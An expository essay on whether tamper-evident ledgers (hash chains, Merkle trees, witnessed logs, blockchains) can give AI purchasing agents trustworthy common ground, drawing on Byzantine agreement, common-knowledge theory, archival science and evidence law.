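# Whether tamper-evident ledgers can give AI agents a trustworthy common ground of facts

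## What a tamper-evident ledger is and why AI agents might share one

A tamper-evident ledger is a record in which readers can detect whether any entry has been changed or deleted. Each entry contains a statement, who wrote it and when. Most such ledgers are append-only, meaning that people and programs can add entries but not change or remove them. Web browsers rely on these ledgers to expose fraudulent website certificates, and cryptocurrencies use them to track who owns what. Since about 2024, some engineers have proposed them for AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as placing orders or sending messages. Agents with different owners would read the same ledger to establish common ground, a set of facts that each agent accepts and knows the others accept. How far would agents be right to trust the facts in such a ledger?

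Suppose three manufacturers each run a purchasing agent. All three agents read the ledger entry "Warehouse 7 holds 400 units", which the warehouse's stock system wrote that morning. Agent A reserves 150 units and records the reservation in the ledger. Agent B does the same for another 150, and agent C, seeing both reservations, takes the last 100. The agents have avoided overbooking the recorded stock without calling the warehouse, which saves everyone trouble if the shelves do hold 400 units. But the ledger would look the same if they held only 40, and all three firms would then have built their production plans on one mistake.

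### Hashes, signatures and chains

The basic tool is the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The common hash function SHA-256 turns any input, whether a word or a film, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) requires that a hash function *h* be easy to compute and that it be infeasible to find two different inputs *x* and *x′* for which *h*(*x*) = *h*(*x′*). Such pairs exist because there are more possible inputs than outputs, so security depends on how hard they are to find. Anyone who has kept the 64 characters for the warehouse entry can tell later whether somebody has changed "400" to "900".

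A hash does not identify an entry's writer, so the writer also needs a digital signature. This takes a private key, which the writer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The writer's software computes the signature from the private key and the entry's hash. Anyone with the public key can then check that the matching private key was used to sign exactly this text. The signature ties the entry to a key but not necessarily to a person or firm, since keys get stolen and platforms often hold them for their users. *The Agent Record* (2026), the 1F916 Protocol Project's draft specification for agents' logs, therefore requires each log's operator to disclose who holds every key.

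Signatures on single entries still leave the sequence open to fraud. Whoever keeps the ledger could drop an entry, or slip in a new one under last week's date. Haber and Stornetta took their remedy from the laboratory notebook, whose sewn and numbered pages make a missing or inserted page obvious. In their scheme a time-stamping service answers the *n*th request with a signed certificate

*C*ₙ = (*n*, *t*ₙ, *id*ₙ, *y*ₙ, *L*ₙ),

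which holds the sequence number, the time, the client's number, the hash of the client's document and some linking information *L*ₙ. The link repeats the time, client and document hash of the previous certificate and adds a hash of that certificate's own link. Each certificate thus fixes all the earlier ones, and the result is a hash chain. To back-date a document, the service would have to work it into certificates that clients already hold. To post-date one, it would need requests that have not yet arrived. One fraud remains, as Haber and Stornetta admit: a wholly false chain, "long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger". They are also careful about what a time-stamp shows. A document may be much older than its stamp, so the stamp is evidence only against back-dating.

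A further weakness is the machine that writes the log. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a method for a computer that an attacker might later take over. After every entry, the computer hashes its secret key, uses the result as the next key and erases the old one. An attacker who breaks in after entry 500 therefore can't find the key needed to forge entry 499. Schneier and Kelsey listed mobile software agents among the possible uses. Nothing can protect entries written after a break-in, however, because the attacker then decides what the machine writes. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the 1998 conference version, states this limit explicitly. This limit is serious for today's AI agents because the harness, the software that runs an agent and calls tools for it, usually writes the agent's log as well.

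### Merkle trees and two kinds of proof

Checking a hash chain is slow because the reader has to follow every link between the entry in question and the latest one. A Merkle tree makes the check shorter. To build one, a program hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that, for a log of 80 million events, a chain might need an 800-megabyte trace to show that one event belongs to the log, while the paper's tree needed 3 kilobytes. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta had already introduced trees to time-stamping in 1992.

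The exact rules below come from Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for the public logs in which certificate authorities enter the certificates they issue to websites. With H for the hash function and || for joining two strings, the hash of an entry is H(0x00 || entry), and the hash of a pair is H(0x01 || left || right). The differing prefixes stop a forger from passing off an inner node of the tree as an entry. Applied to the warehouse ledger, the rules give this tree:

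```
                 k  (root)
               /   \
             /       \
            g         h
           / \       / \
          a   b     c   d
          |   |     |   |
         E1  E2    E3  E4

E1  Warehouse 7 holds 400 units
E2  Agent A reserves 150
E3  Agent B reserves 150
E4  Agent C reserves 100
```

If someone changes "400" to "900" in E1 after all four entries are in place, the hash *a* changes, and so do *g*, which depends on *a*, and the root *k*. The other four hashes (*b*, *c*, *d* and *h*) stay the same. A reader who kept the old root can compare it with the new one and see that something has changed. Without the old root, the reader can't detect the change, because the ledger's operator can recompute the tree to match the altered entry. For this reason, transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, a guide to the open-source log software Trillian, tells readers to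 store old roots themselves.

An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is in the ledger with a given root. Suppose agent B wants to check E1 without downloading the whole ledger. The operator sends two hashes, *b* and *h*. Agent B hashes E1 to get *a*, combines *a* with *b* to get *g*, combines *g* with *h*, and compares the result with the root *k*. For a ledger of a million entries, the proof would need about twenty hashes.

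A consistency proof shows that a later ledger extends an earlier one. Agent C first read the ledger when it had three entries and saved the root, which was H(0x01 || *g* || *c*) because the third entry had no partner yet. After C's own reservation, the ledger has four entries and the root *k*. The operator now sends *c*, *d* and *g*. Agent C recomputes the old root from *g* and *c* and compares it with the saved copy. It then computes *h* from *c* and *d*, computes the new root from *g* and *h*, and compares that with *k*. If both roots match, the first three entries are the same, and in the same order, in both ledgers. The proof grows slowly with the ledger, never exceeding ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes for *n* entries.

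Tamper evidence depends on somebody running the checks. Crosby and Wallach assume an untrusted operator and at least one incorruptible auditor, and note that an operator who knows nobody will audit a new entry can tamper with it freely. An agent that reads entries without ever requesting a proof gets no protection from the tree.

### Who keeps the ledger

Different institutions can use the same mathematics. In the simplest arrangement, one operator keeps the log. The open-source tool *arcaeon-ledger*, for example, writes an agent's actions as a hash chain to a single file on the owner's disk. Its documentation acknowledges that a file with its latest rows cut off still passes the check, and that the owner can rebuild the whole chain from the first row. Such a log is useful for detecting accidental changes and clumsy tampering by intruders, but it is weak evidence against the operator. The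 operator could also show agent A one version and agent B another, a fraud known as a split view. Laurie and colleagues concede that their own proofs do not rule this out.

A log with witnesses has one operator, but independent parties, the witnesses, check that each new root extends the last one they saw and then sign it. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, readers can require signatures from several witnesses before they trust a proof. The 1F916 Protocol Project's log works this way, publishing a signed root every five minutes without a blockchain or fees.

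A blockchain is a ledger with no single operator. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), from the American standards institute NIST, describes a ledger that a community shares and in which, "under normal operation", nobody can change a published transaction. Outside normal operation, people can agree to change the software, as Ethereum's users did in 2016 to return stolen funds. Many computers, called nodes, hold copies of the ledger and follow a common procedure to decide which batch of entries comes next. In proof-of-work systems such as Bitcoin, the nodes race to find a hash that begins with enough zeros, and the winner proposes the batch. In proof-of-stake systems such as Ethereum, the procedure picks a proposer from those who have deposited money, and others vote. *Cryptographic Truth*, an essay from Chainlink, a project that supplies blockchains with outside data, puts the time for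 an Ethereum entry to become final at around 14 minutes.

The nodes agree on the order of entries and on whether each one is valid under the ledger's rules, which require, for example, that the right key signed it and that it doesn't spend a coin that was already spent. They don't check whether an entry about the physical world, such as a record of what Warehouse 7 contains, is true.

### What engineers propose for agents

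Some of the proposals concern memory. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes that most memory systems assume a single agent. When several agents share a memory, someone has to settle which agent may read what, which of two conflicting facts prevails, who wrote an item, and when it has gone stale. The warehouse entry, for example, goes stale within hours, as soon as a lorry leaves. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) builds long-term memory on an append-only log to which several agents can write at once. The system puts all entries in a single order, encrypts them, and uses counters to detect when an attacker restores an old copy. But it keeps one log per application, so it does not by itself connect firms that distrust each other. An anonymous technical disclosure, *Distributed Ledger-Based Provenance Tracking and Verification for Multi-Agent AI Knowledge Systems*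 (2026), would attach a ledger record to each claim in a shared knowledge store. Separate agents would test the claim, for instance by calling the programming interface it describes, and sign the result. The system would hold back claims whose trust score is too low.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found far more effort going into storing and retrieving information than into governing or repairing it. It describes how a months-old summary can override fresh evidence because the agent retrieves it more readily, and how planted memories can take effect long after the attacker has gone.

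Logs of agents' actions are a second and busier line of work. In February 2026, *Right to History* (2026) claimed that nobody had yet applied the certificate logs' method to agents' actions at the operating-system level, and presented a system that does. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors agents' audit trails on a blockchain, which keeps a copy of the evidence out of the operator's reach. The designs differ most over who signs. In some schemes, the agent's own platform signs a receipt for each action. *Notarized Agents* (2026) compares these with its own proposal, in which the service that receives the request signs. At Warehouse 7, agent A's platform would certify that A sent an order under the first approach, and the warehouse's server would certify that an order arrived under the second. The server is then a second writer outside the harness, with its own record of the same event.

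*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) concludes that before a company can say its logs are complete, it must test them against that second record, which the agent does not write. Even an intact chain does not reveal an action that was never recorded in it. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, has drafted a requirement that agents' audit records be tamper-evident. The paper also finds that the draft's minimum fields include the action an agent requested but omit details such as the recipient, so a compliant log could show that an agent made a payment but not who received it.

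Registries meet the more basic need to know whom one is dealing with. *DART* (2026) maintains four lists using smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that run automatically on the entries they receive. The lists cover agents (with their keys, declared abilities and deposits), tasks, actions and reputations. Because blockchain storage is expensive, the action list holds only hashes of the finished work and the scores it received, while the work itself is stored elsewhere. Ethereum developers have a comparable registry standard, ERC-8004.

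Finally, agents could pass signed claims to one another. In the 1F916 Protocol Project's format, each claim identifies its issuer, subject and evidence, and the log records when it appeared. Another agent may dispute the claim but must state what would make it withdraw the dispute. The original claim stays in place. Registries must not reduce these claims to a reputation score, whereas *DART* does. The project reports a working registry with more than 600 agents. By August 2026, nobody outside the project had rebuilt the checking software from the specification.

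### What proponents expect, and the objection

A shared ledger is most clearly attractive where several parties now keep separate records. The blog essay *A signed handshake* describes a traveller's agent arranging a trip with the agents of a hotel, an airline and a car-rental firm. The booking takes effect only when all of them agree, so the traveller can't be left with a room but no flight, and the parties can settle a later dispute over a $250 bill by checking the signed record. Alkimi (2026), a vendor in the advertising market, simulated agents trading advertisements and reported that with separate databases, 76.7% of deal value was mispriced while passing the usual checks. With one shared record, what it calls dimensional divergence fell to 0.19%, and the same agents produced 3.5% more deal value. These figures come from the vendor's own model, averaged over three runs, so they are better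 evidence of what proponents expect than of what would happen. The mechanism is still plausible, because two firms that write to one record cannot end up with two versions of the contract.

Chainlink goes further, calling the product of such systems "cryptographic truth" and describing it as "more accurate, accessible, auditable, and tamper-proof than current alternatives". The claim of accuracy is doubtful, because Chainlink's own essay grants that facts from outside a blockchain can be subjective or expensive to verify, and that a blockchain needs oracles, services that report such facts to it. Crosby and Wallach note that a malicious client could insert garbage into a log, and promise only that nobody can later hide or alter it unnoticed. *arcaeon-ledger*'s developers call a tamper-evident record of a model's invention "a hallucination with a checksum". A ledger preserves a false input,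 an entry that was already untrue when someone wrote it, as faithfully as a true one. Sharing a ledger may even make errors harder to catch, because three agents with separate sources might have noticed that their figures for Warehouse 7 disagreed.

Proponents reasonably reply that a signed false entry has an author who cannot quietly withdraw it, and that once the error is discovered, the ledger helps identify everyone who relied on it. Certificate logs work this way. They let a website's owner find a bad certificate, though they don't prevent one from being issued. But the owner already knows which certificates are genuine, whereas the three purchasing agents don't know what is on the shelves of Warehouse 7. Someone who does know would have to read the entry and object.

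For any entry on which agents are to act, the evidence therefore has to answer four separate questions:

1. Do all the agents see it, or has the operator shown some of them a different ledger?
2. Is it unchanged since its writer entered it?
3. Who wrote it, and who controlled the key?
4. Is it true?

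## Theory: what agents know when they agree on a record

Computer scientists took up the first of these questions, whether all the agents see the same entry, decades before there were blockchains. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, worked partly with NASA money on systems in which several processors must act on the same readings. Each of *n* processors holds a private value, such as its clock time or the reading of a sensor. Up to *f* of the processors are faulty, nobody knows which, and a faulty one may send different values to different recipients. After exchanging messages, every processor draws up a list with one value for each of the *n*. A method solves the problem if it meets two conditions, which computer scientists now call agreement and validity:

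1. Agreement: all non-faulty processors draw up the same list.
2. Validity: for each non-faulty processor, the list gives the private value which that processor held.

For a faulty processor the list may give any value at all, provided that it is the same in every non-faulty processor's list.

### Why three parties are too few

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) retold the problem as a story about an army with traitors among its generals, which gave the Byzantine agreement problem its name. Their argument about three generals also applies to Warehouse 7 if at most one of the stock server, agent A and agent B is faulty. Suppose the server sends A the figure 400, and B tells A that the server sent it 40. If B is faulty, the server is honest and validity requires A to record 400. But A would receive exactly the same messages if the server were faulty and had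 sent 400 to A and 40 to B, so A has to record 400 in that case too. By the same reasoning, B has to record 40, and agreement fails. Before Pease and colleagues published this result, engineers generally assumed that a system of three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them.

Adding a fourth party solves the problem. With agents A, B and C, each agent passes the figure it got from the server to the other two, then takes the majority of the three reports it holds. If an honest server sends 400 and C misreports it, A and B each still hold two reports of 400. If a faulty server sends out 400, 40 and 900, all three agents end up with the same three figures, find no majority and fall back on the same default. In general, a solution for *n* parties, *f* of them faulty, exists only if *n* > 3*f*. The proof for larger groups has three parties each simulate a third of the group. A method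 for six parties with two faults would then give a method for three parties with one fault, which is impossible.

Signatures remove this bound. If B can pass on only what the server signed, B cannot invent the figure 40. If the server signs 400 for A and 40 for B, the two agents see the conflict when they compare messages, and both then apply the same rule for choosing a figure. Lamport and colleagues give such a method, which works with any number of traitors but requires honest parties to be able to tell when a message is missing.

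Despite its name, validity concerns what an honest participant proposed, whether or not that was true. Suppose a stock server's database lists 400 units because somebody scanned the wrong pallet, but the shelves hold 40. The server counts as non-faulty if it passes on the database figure accurately. Validity then obliges every honest agent to record 400, and a method that led them to record 40 would violate the specification. Lamport and colleagues warn that "a faulty input device may provide meaningless input values" and that their algorithms can only ensure that all the processors use the same value. For an important input, they recommend several separate devices, such as several radars in a missile defence system. The processors must still run the agreement procedure on the radars' readings, or each might act on a different set.

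### Common knowledge

Agents that have recorded the same figure may still be unsure what the others know. Suppose agents A and B can afford a lorry to Warehouse 7 only if both place an order today. A has to know the stock and know that B knows it, and it also matters to A whether B knows that A knows. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines such chains precisely. In the definition it uses most, a processor knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible history of the system that looks the same to that processor. Write E*φ* for "everyone in the group knows *φ*", E²*φ* for "everyone knows that everyone knows *φ*", and so on. The fact *φ* is common knowledge if Eᵏ*φ* holds for every *k*. Common ground requires only the first two levels, with acceptance in place of knowledge.

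The higher levels can matter. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both know that somebody is muddy, but Alice can't be sure that Bob knows it, because her own forehead might be clean. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time. Alice reasons that Bob would have said yes if her forehead were clean, so she says yes the second time. Bob reasons the same way and also says yes. If the father had told each child privately, neither would ever have worked it out. This is a good argument for a public ledger over a set of private messages, since a reader of the ledger also learns what the other readers can see.

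But a network can't reproduce the father's announcement exactly. Halpern and Moses show why with two generals on opposite hills, who will win only if they attack together. They communicate by a messenger whom the enemy may catch. General A proposes attacking at dawn, but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived. General B sends an acknowledgement, but then won't attack without knowing that it arrived. Suppose a plan worked after some number of messages had been delivered. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the recipient must attack either way, and the last message was unnecessary. The same argument applies to each earlier message, so B would have to attack without ever having heard of the plan. Therefore, no plan can guarantee a joint attack, even if every message arrives.

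The general theorem is that when messages may fail to arrive, nothing becomes common knowledge that would not have become so without any messages. The same holds when messages always arrive but may take arbitrarily long. A known limit on the delay is not enough to make common knowledge possible either. Suppose a message takes either no time or exactly *ε* seconds, and doesn't carry its sending time. Each further level of "A knows that B knows" then takes another *ε* seconds, so the infinite chain that common knowledge requires is never complete.

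Working systems still coordinate, because most tasks need less than common knowledge. Halpern and Moses define weaker forms, such as one in which all parties learn the fact within *ε* seconds of one another, or one in which each party knows it when its own clock shows an agreed time. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) instead revises the definition of common knowledge so that it can arise in changing settings where the traditional kind does not.

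Halpern and Pass (2017), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol*, worked out which form a blockchain supplies. At any moment, the participants' copies of a blockchain may differ near the end, and recent entries may still drop out. Halpern and Pass rely on two properties:

- Consistency: whatever an honest participant's copy contains, leaving aside the last *T* entries, will stand in every honest participant's copy from then on.
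- Growth: within a time Δ, every honest participant's copy is at least as long as any honest participant's copy is now.

Consistency alone is not enough, because A might see *T* entries after the contract while B's copy has stopped growing, and B would then never learn that A can rely on the contract. Together, the two properties are necessary and sufficient for every honest participant, including those who join later, to know within Δ that the entry is settled, and that within a further Δ all the others will know this, and so on. Bitcoin's protocol provides both properties only with high probability, and only if most participants are honest and the difficulty of adding entries suits the network's delays.

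This is enough for some contracts. Halpern and Pass consider two parties who each want to sign once a certain event has happened, where anyone who signs alone suffers a ruinous loss. Each can safely sign on seeing the event in the settled part of its ledger, because the other will do so within Δ. Other contracts need more, such as a guarantee that a party can get its own entry onto the ledger in time, which neither property provides. Halpern and Pass also define an event as a set of possible ledger contents, so the parties would sign even if the ledger recorded a delivery that never took place.

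Halpern and Moses require that only true things can be known. If the shelves of Warehouse 7 hold 40 units, "Warehouse 7 holds 400 units" is not common knowledge in any form, however many agents have read it. The agents can still come to know together, with a short delay and a small chance of error, that the entry is on the ledger.

### Split views and witnesses

Halpern and Moses mention one case in which all these levels are equivalent. If the processors share a single memory and base their knowledge on its contents, anything one of them knows is immediately common knowledge. A log with a single operator looks like such a memory to its readers, but the operator may be keeping two versions and showing them to different readers.

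Suppose the operator shows agent A a tree whose first entry gives 400 units and agent B a tree whose first entry gives 40, then maintains both trees correctly. Each agent receives valid inclusion and consistency proofs for as long as the fraud lasts. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) points out that an operator can always do this if readers communicate only with the operator. A consistency proof covers only a reader's own earlier views, as Treitz and Künnemann (2026) explain in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*. A thief with the operator's signing key could also show false logs to chosen victims without the operator noticing, according to *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015).

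A and B can expose the fraud by comparing roots. If both hold a root for four entries, the roots should be identical. If A's root covers four entries and B's covers six, the agents can ask the operator for a consistency proof between them, which it cannot produce. Because the operator signed the roots, the agents can also show others who is to blame, as *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) observes. The lieutenants in Lamport and colleagues' paper catch a treacherous commander in the same way, by finding his signature on two different orders.

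Engineers have designed ways to exchange roots, which they call gossip, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a finding of "next to no deployment in the wild". Gossip also can't detect when a certificate log signs a promise to include a certificate and then leaves it out of the tree that everyone sees, because all the roots still match. Treitz and Künnemann used an automated prover to analyse certificate logs and found that gossip did not remove the need to trust the log, but having an auditor check the signed promises did. Web browsers accept these promises without asking for an inclusion proof, partly because the request would reveal which sites a user visits. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda notes that readers check the inclusion proofs themselves in newer designs, which seems the better model for purchasing agents.

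Witnesses compare roots for readers, and each signs a new root only if it extends the last one it saw. In the 1F916 Protocol Project's design, they publish their signatures where the operator can't write. One trustworthy witness is enough to show that a log is append-only, according to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, but it takes a quorum to show that everybody sees the same log.

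The size of the quorum follows from counting. If *f* of *N* witnesses are dishonest and agents accept a root only when it has *k* signatures, two conflicting roots would need 2*k* signatures between them, so at least 2*k* − *N* witnesses would have to sign both. Honest witnesses never do that, so agents can't accept both roots if 2*k* − *N* > *f*. But *k* can't be more than *N* − *f*, or the dishonest witnesses could block every root by refusing to sign. Both conditions can hold only if *N* > 3*f*, which is again the bound of Pease and colleagues. It applies despite the signatures because an agent can't tell a witness that refuses to sign from one that is slow. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* gives an example in which more than 3,000 witnesses can withstand 1,000 colluders.

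The count assumes that all the agents use one list of witnesses. Meiklejohn and colleagues let each reader decide whose signatures to require, so the lists can differ. If A trusts five witnesses and B trusts five others, an operator could show each group a different tree, and all ten could sign in good faith. The witnesses also have to be independent of one another. Transparency.dev reports 15 witness devices held by separate custodians, but a single team runs the network and backs it with its own reputation.

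A witness's first signature on a log should be trusted less than later ones. The witness has no earlier root to compare, so it can confirm only that the operator signed this one, which an operator who had just rewritten the log would also have done. An operator can put a witness back in this position by renaming the log. The 1F916 Protocol Project therefore forbids checking software to treat the first root a witness signs as witnessed. Later signatures are evidence only about the log's history, because witnesses don't examine what the entries assert.

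### How much an entry is worth as evidence

An agent that has made all these checks still has to decide how strongly to believe the entry. Suppose agent A initially thinks Warehouse 7 is as likely as not to have the 400 units, and the stock system is right 95% of the time whether or not the units are there. A would then read "400 units" with probability 0.95 if they are there and 0.05 if they are not. By Bayes' rule, A multiplies its prior odds by the ratio of these probabilities, 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so even odds become 19 to 1, or 95% confidence.

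If the same figure is stored in an ordinary database, there might be a 10% chance that somebody later replaced the record with "400 units" regardless of the truth. If the goods are there, A reads "400 units" with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.955. If they aren't, A still reads it with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.145. A's confidence then falls to 0.955 / (0.955 + 0.145), or about 87%.

| Situation | Chance of reading "400 units" if true | Chance of reading it if false | Confidence |
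|---|---|---|---|
| Record unchanged since the stock system wrote it | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 10% chance that somebody replaced it afterwards | 0.955 | 0.145 | 87% |
| 10% chance that an adversary controlled the stock system | 0.955 | 0.145 | 87% |
| Adversary certainly controlled the stock system | 1 | 1 | 50% |

A tamper-evident ledger can move A from the second row to the first. If the proofs check out against a root that A has good reason to trust, A can rule out a later replacement and return to 95%. If they fail, A should disregard the entry and go back to even odds. No proof can lift A above 95%, because in the other 5% of cases the entry was already wrong when the stock system wrote it.

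In the third row the chance of interference is the same 10%, but the interference comes before the writing. The arithmetic does not change. This time, though, every hash and signature is in order, and the ledger leaves A at 87%. If the adversary is certain to control the source, A reads "400 units" whether or not the goods exist, and the entry carries no information. (An adversary who always wrote the opposite of the truth would be informative to anyone who knew it, so a competent one writes "400 units" every time.)

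Whether a ledger is worth its cost depends partly on how likely an entry is to be replaced later. If that chance is *r*, A's confidence without a ledger is (0.95 + 0.05*r*) / (1 + *r*). At *r* = 1% that is already 94%, so a ledger would add about one percentage point. Halving the stock system's error rate would add more, raising A's confidence to about 97% without a ledger. A's confidence also depends on its prior. If A had thought there was only a one in five chance that the goods were there, a perfectly preserved entry would leave it at 83%.

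### The cost of reading one source

Suppose now that five agents rely on the entry, and that its source has a 5% error rate. Each agent is as accurate as it would be with a separate source of the same quality, but their errors now coincide. All five are wrong together 5% of the time, compared with about 3 times in 10 million (0.05⁵) if they used five independent sources.

If the five agents had independent sources, at least two of them would disagree roughly 23% of the time, and each disagreement would be a reason to ring the warehouse. Sharing a ledger can also lead agents to count the same evidence more than once. Five independent reports of "400 units" would turn even odds into 19⁵ to 1, or nearly 2.5 million to 1. If five agents read the same entry and confirm it to one another, the odds are still 19 to 1, and an agent that treated their messages as separate evidence would be far too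 confident.

Real sources are rarely identical or fully independent. Two stock counts may come from one scanner, and two language models may share a blind spot. Even a 1% chance of a fault that affects all five sources raises the chance of a joint error to about 1%, some 30,000 times the figure for independent sources. The advice of Lamport and colleagues about radars therefore also applies to warehouses. The agents could compare the stock system's figure with a delivery firm's count and a camera's count, each entered under its own key. They could tell from the signatures that three different keys signed the entries, but not whether two of the counts came from the same spreadsheet.

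## Theory: which facts a ledger can settle and what the others need

The entries in the warehouse ledger are not all of one kind. "Warehouse 7 holds 400 units" is false if the shelves hold 40, whatever the agents have agreed. "Agent A reserves 150 units" can't be false in that way, because agent A makes the reservation by writing it. How much an agent should check before it acts depends on the kind of fact:

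| Kind of fact | Example of an entry | What the ledger settles | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created by the ledger | "Agent A reserves 150 units" | That A has a reservation, and that it came before B's | Whether there is anything to reserve |
| Who said what, and when | "Agent B offers $12 a unit" | That B's key signed the offer, and where it falls in the sequence | Whether B's owner authorised it |
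| Result that anyone can recompute | "The shortest round of these six deliveries is 212 km" | Which distances and which answer the writer put forward | The answer, until a reader tries all 720 orders; also whether the distances are right |
| Publicly observable event | "The euro closed at $1.17 on Tuesday" | That the writer reported this | Whether it is true, though any agent can look it up |
| Privately observed event | "Warehouse 7 holds 400 units" | That the writer reported this | Whether it is true, which few can check |
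| Matter of interpretation | "The goods arrived in acceptable condition" | Who judged them acceptable | What "acceptable" means, and whether they were |

### Facts that a ledger creates

Agent A's reservation is an institutional fact, which holds only because people accept that it does. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle explains such facts by contrasting two uses of words. An assertion, such as "the cat is on the mat", is supposed to match a world that exists independently of it, and is true or false depending on whether it does. A declaration makes something so by representing it as so, as when a chair adjourns a meeting by saying "the meeting is adjourned".

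Many institutional facts fit the formula "X counts as Y in context C", as when a printed piece of paper counts as twenty euros. Searle came to think that a declaration can also create an institutional fact without any X. Most money in a bank has no physical existence apart from the bank's record, and changing the record changes how much money the customer has. A cryptocurrency balance works the same way. An entry that moves five coins from A to B is the transfer itself, so it can't be an inaccurate report of the transfer.

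Searle adds that such facts build on one another. Certain sounds count as a sentence, the sentence as a promise, and the promise as a contract. At Warehouse 7, a signed message counts as a reservation, and under the firms' agreement a reservation may count as an order, which obliges the buyer to pay. Each step can be valid under the rules, but they all depend on the warehouse actually having the 40 units.

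Smith and Searle (2003), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, debated whether a record can be the thing it records. Barry Smith objected that a trace on a bank's computer only represents money, as a deed only represents ownership. In his example, a murderer who hides the owner's body and alters the land register counts as the owner of the house but is not the owner. He also gives a real case from eastern Germany, where officials blacked out titles in the land registers between 1945 and 1949 and wrote in new ones. *Legal Facts and Dependence on Representations* points out that an institutional fact can also hold without any record of it.

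The objection is stronger for houses than for coins. Courts can overrule a land register, whereas users of a cryptocurrency normally recognise no other record of who owns what (though they can change their minds, as Ethereum's users did in 2016). *Understanding the Blockchain Oracle Problem* (Caldarelli, 2020) describes a smart contract that transfers the title to a house while the former owner refuses to leave. The buyer then needs a government to enforce the transfer. A ledger can therefore create a fact only among people who treat it as final, and agent A's reservation is useful only if the warehouse has agreed to honour it.

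### Facts that somebody has to check

A ledger settles less about the other kinds of fact than it may seem to. Even the time of an entry is less certain than its place in the order. Lemieux (2017) writes in *Blockchain and Distributed Ledgers as Trusted Recordkeeping Systems* that in some blockchains a node sets its clock by the median of the times its peers report, so an attacker who connects under many identities can push that clock forward or back.

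Caldarelli separates data that the parties can check from data that they can't. Any agent can catch an oracle reporting a wrong exchange rate by looking at the exchanges. But the agents have to trust the oracle for a warehouse count, and the more the contract is worth, the more somebody gains by corrupting the oracle.

Parties can avoid some arguments about interpretation by agreeing in advance to accept a named inspector's ruling. "Acceptable for the purposes of this contract" then becomes an institutional fact, like an umpire's call. The ruling settles the matter even if the inspector is wrong, though the parties may still disagree about what the inspector was supposed to decide.

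### Authentic, reliable and accurate

Archivists named these differences long before blockchains existed. Duranti (1995), in *Reliability and Authenticity*, calls a record authentic if it is the document it claims to be, and reliable if it can stand for the fact it records, as a certificate of citizenship does. Proving that a record is authentic does not make it more reliable. An electronic message written without a fixed procedure "does not become reliable when electronically sealed or time stamped".

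For Duranti, a record's reliability depends only on whether it has all the parts it should have, such as a date and a signature, and on how strictly rules governed its making. A copy can therefore be more reliable than its original. In Roman towns, officials copied private agreements into public registers, and the copy was more reliable than the agreement because a public procedure had produced it.

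Lemieux treats accuracy, the truth of a record's content, as a third requirement. Suppose a trained clerk at Warehouse 7 follows the procedure for the morning count, and the entry has the right signature. The entry is authentic and reliable, but it is still inaccurate if the clerk scanned the wrong pallet.

Lemieux concludes that blockchains are good at protecting records from later change but should, in theory, bring no material improvement in reliability or accuracy, which depend on the system that produced the record. Lemieux had reached a similar conclusion in *Trusting records* (2016) about a proposed land registry in a developing country. This is slightly too harsh by Duranti's test, because a ledger's software can reject entries that lack a date, a signature or a unit of measurement. But software can also introduce errors. In 2017 Lemieux expected smart contracts to harm accuracy more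 often than they helped it, because their code did not always do what its programmers intended.

### What courts ask of a record

Courts face the same problem when somebody offers a document as proof of an event. American courts exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts, unless an exception applies. The drafters' notes to the federal rules, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), list three factors for weighing a witness's testimony: perception, memory and narration. A ledger can replace memory from the moment an entry is written, but it doesn't help if a clerk misread the label or typed 400 instead of 40.

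Business records are one exception. The older wording of the federal rule, in OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 803*, requires that the record come from a person with knowledge, at or near the time of the event, and that the business regularly make and keep such records. According to *§ 33.10 Business Records*, the usual reasons for trusting these records are that firms check them systematically, form habits of precision, rely on them and require employees to be accurate. Under the current *Rule 803*, a record does not qualify if the opponent shows that its source or the way it was prepared indicates a lack of trustworthiness.

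Lawmakers who have dealt with blockchains separate the two questions as archivists do. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *§ 1913. Blockchain enabling*, the state's courts presume that a record verified through a blockchain is authentic and that its date and writer are correct. The presumption does not extend to "the truthfulness, validity, or legal status of the contents". Under the Supreme People's Court's *Online Litigation Rules of the People's Courts* (2021), Chinese judges may presume that nobody tampered with data after they were uploaded to a blockchain. If a party gives grounds to think the data were already false when uploaded, the court must investigate. It may require the party who submitted the data to prove that they were authentic before the upload, and may consider how a system generated them, third-party testimony and related data.

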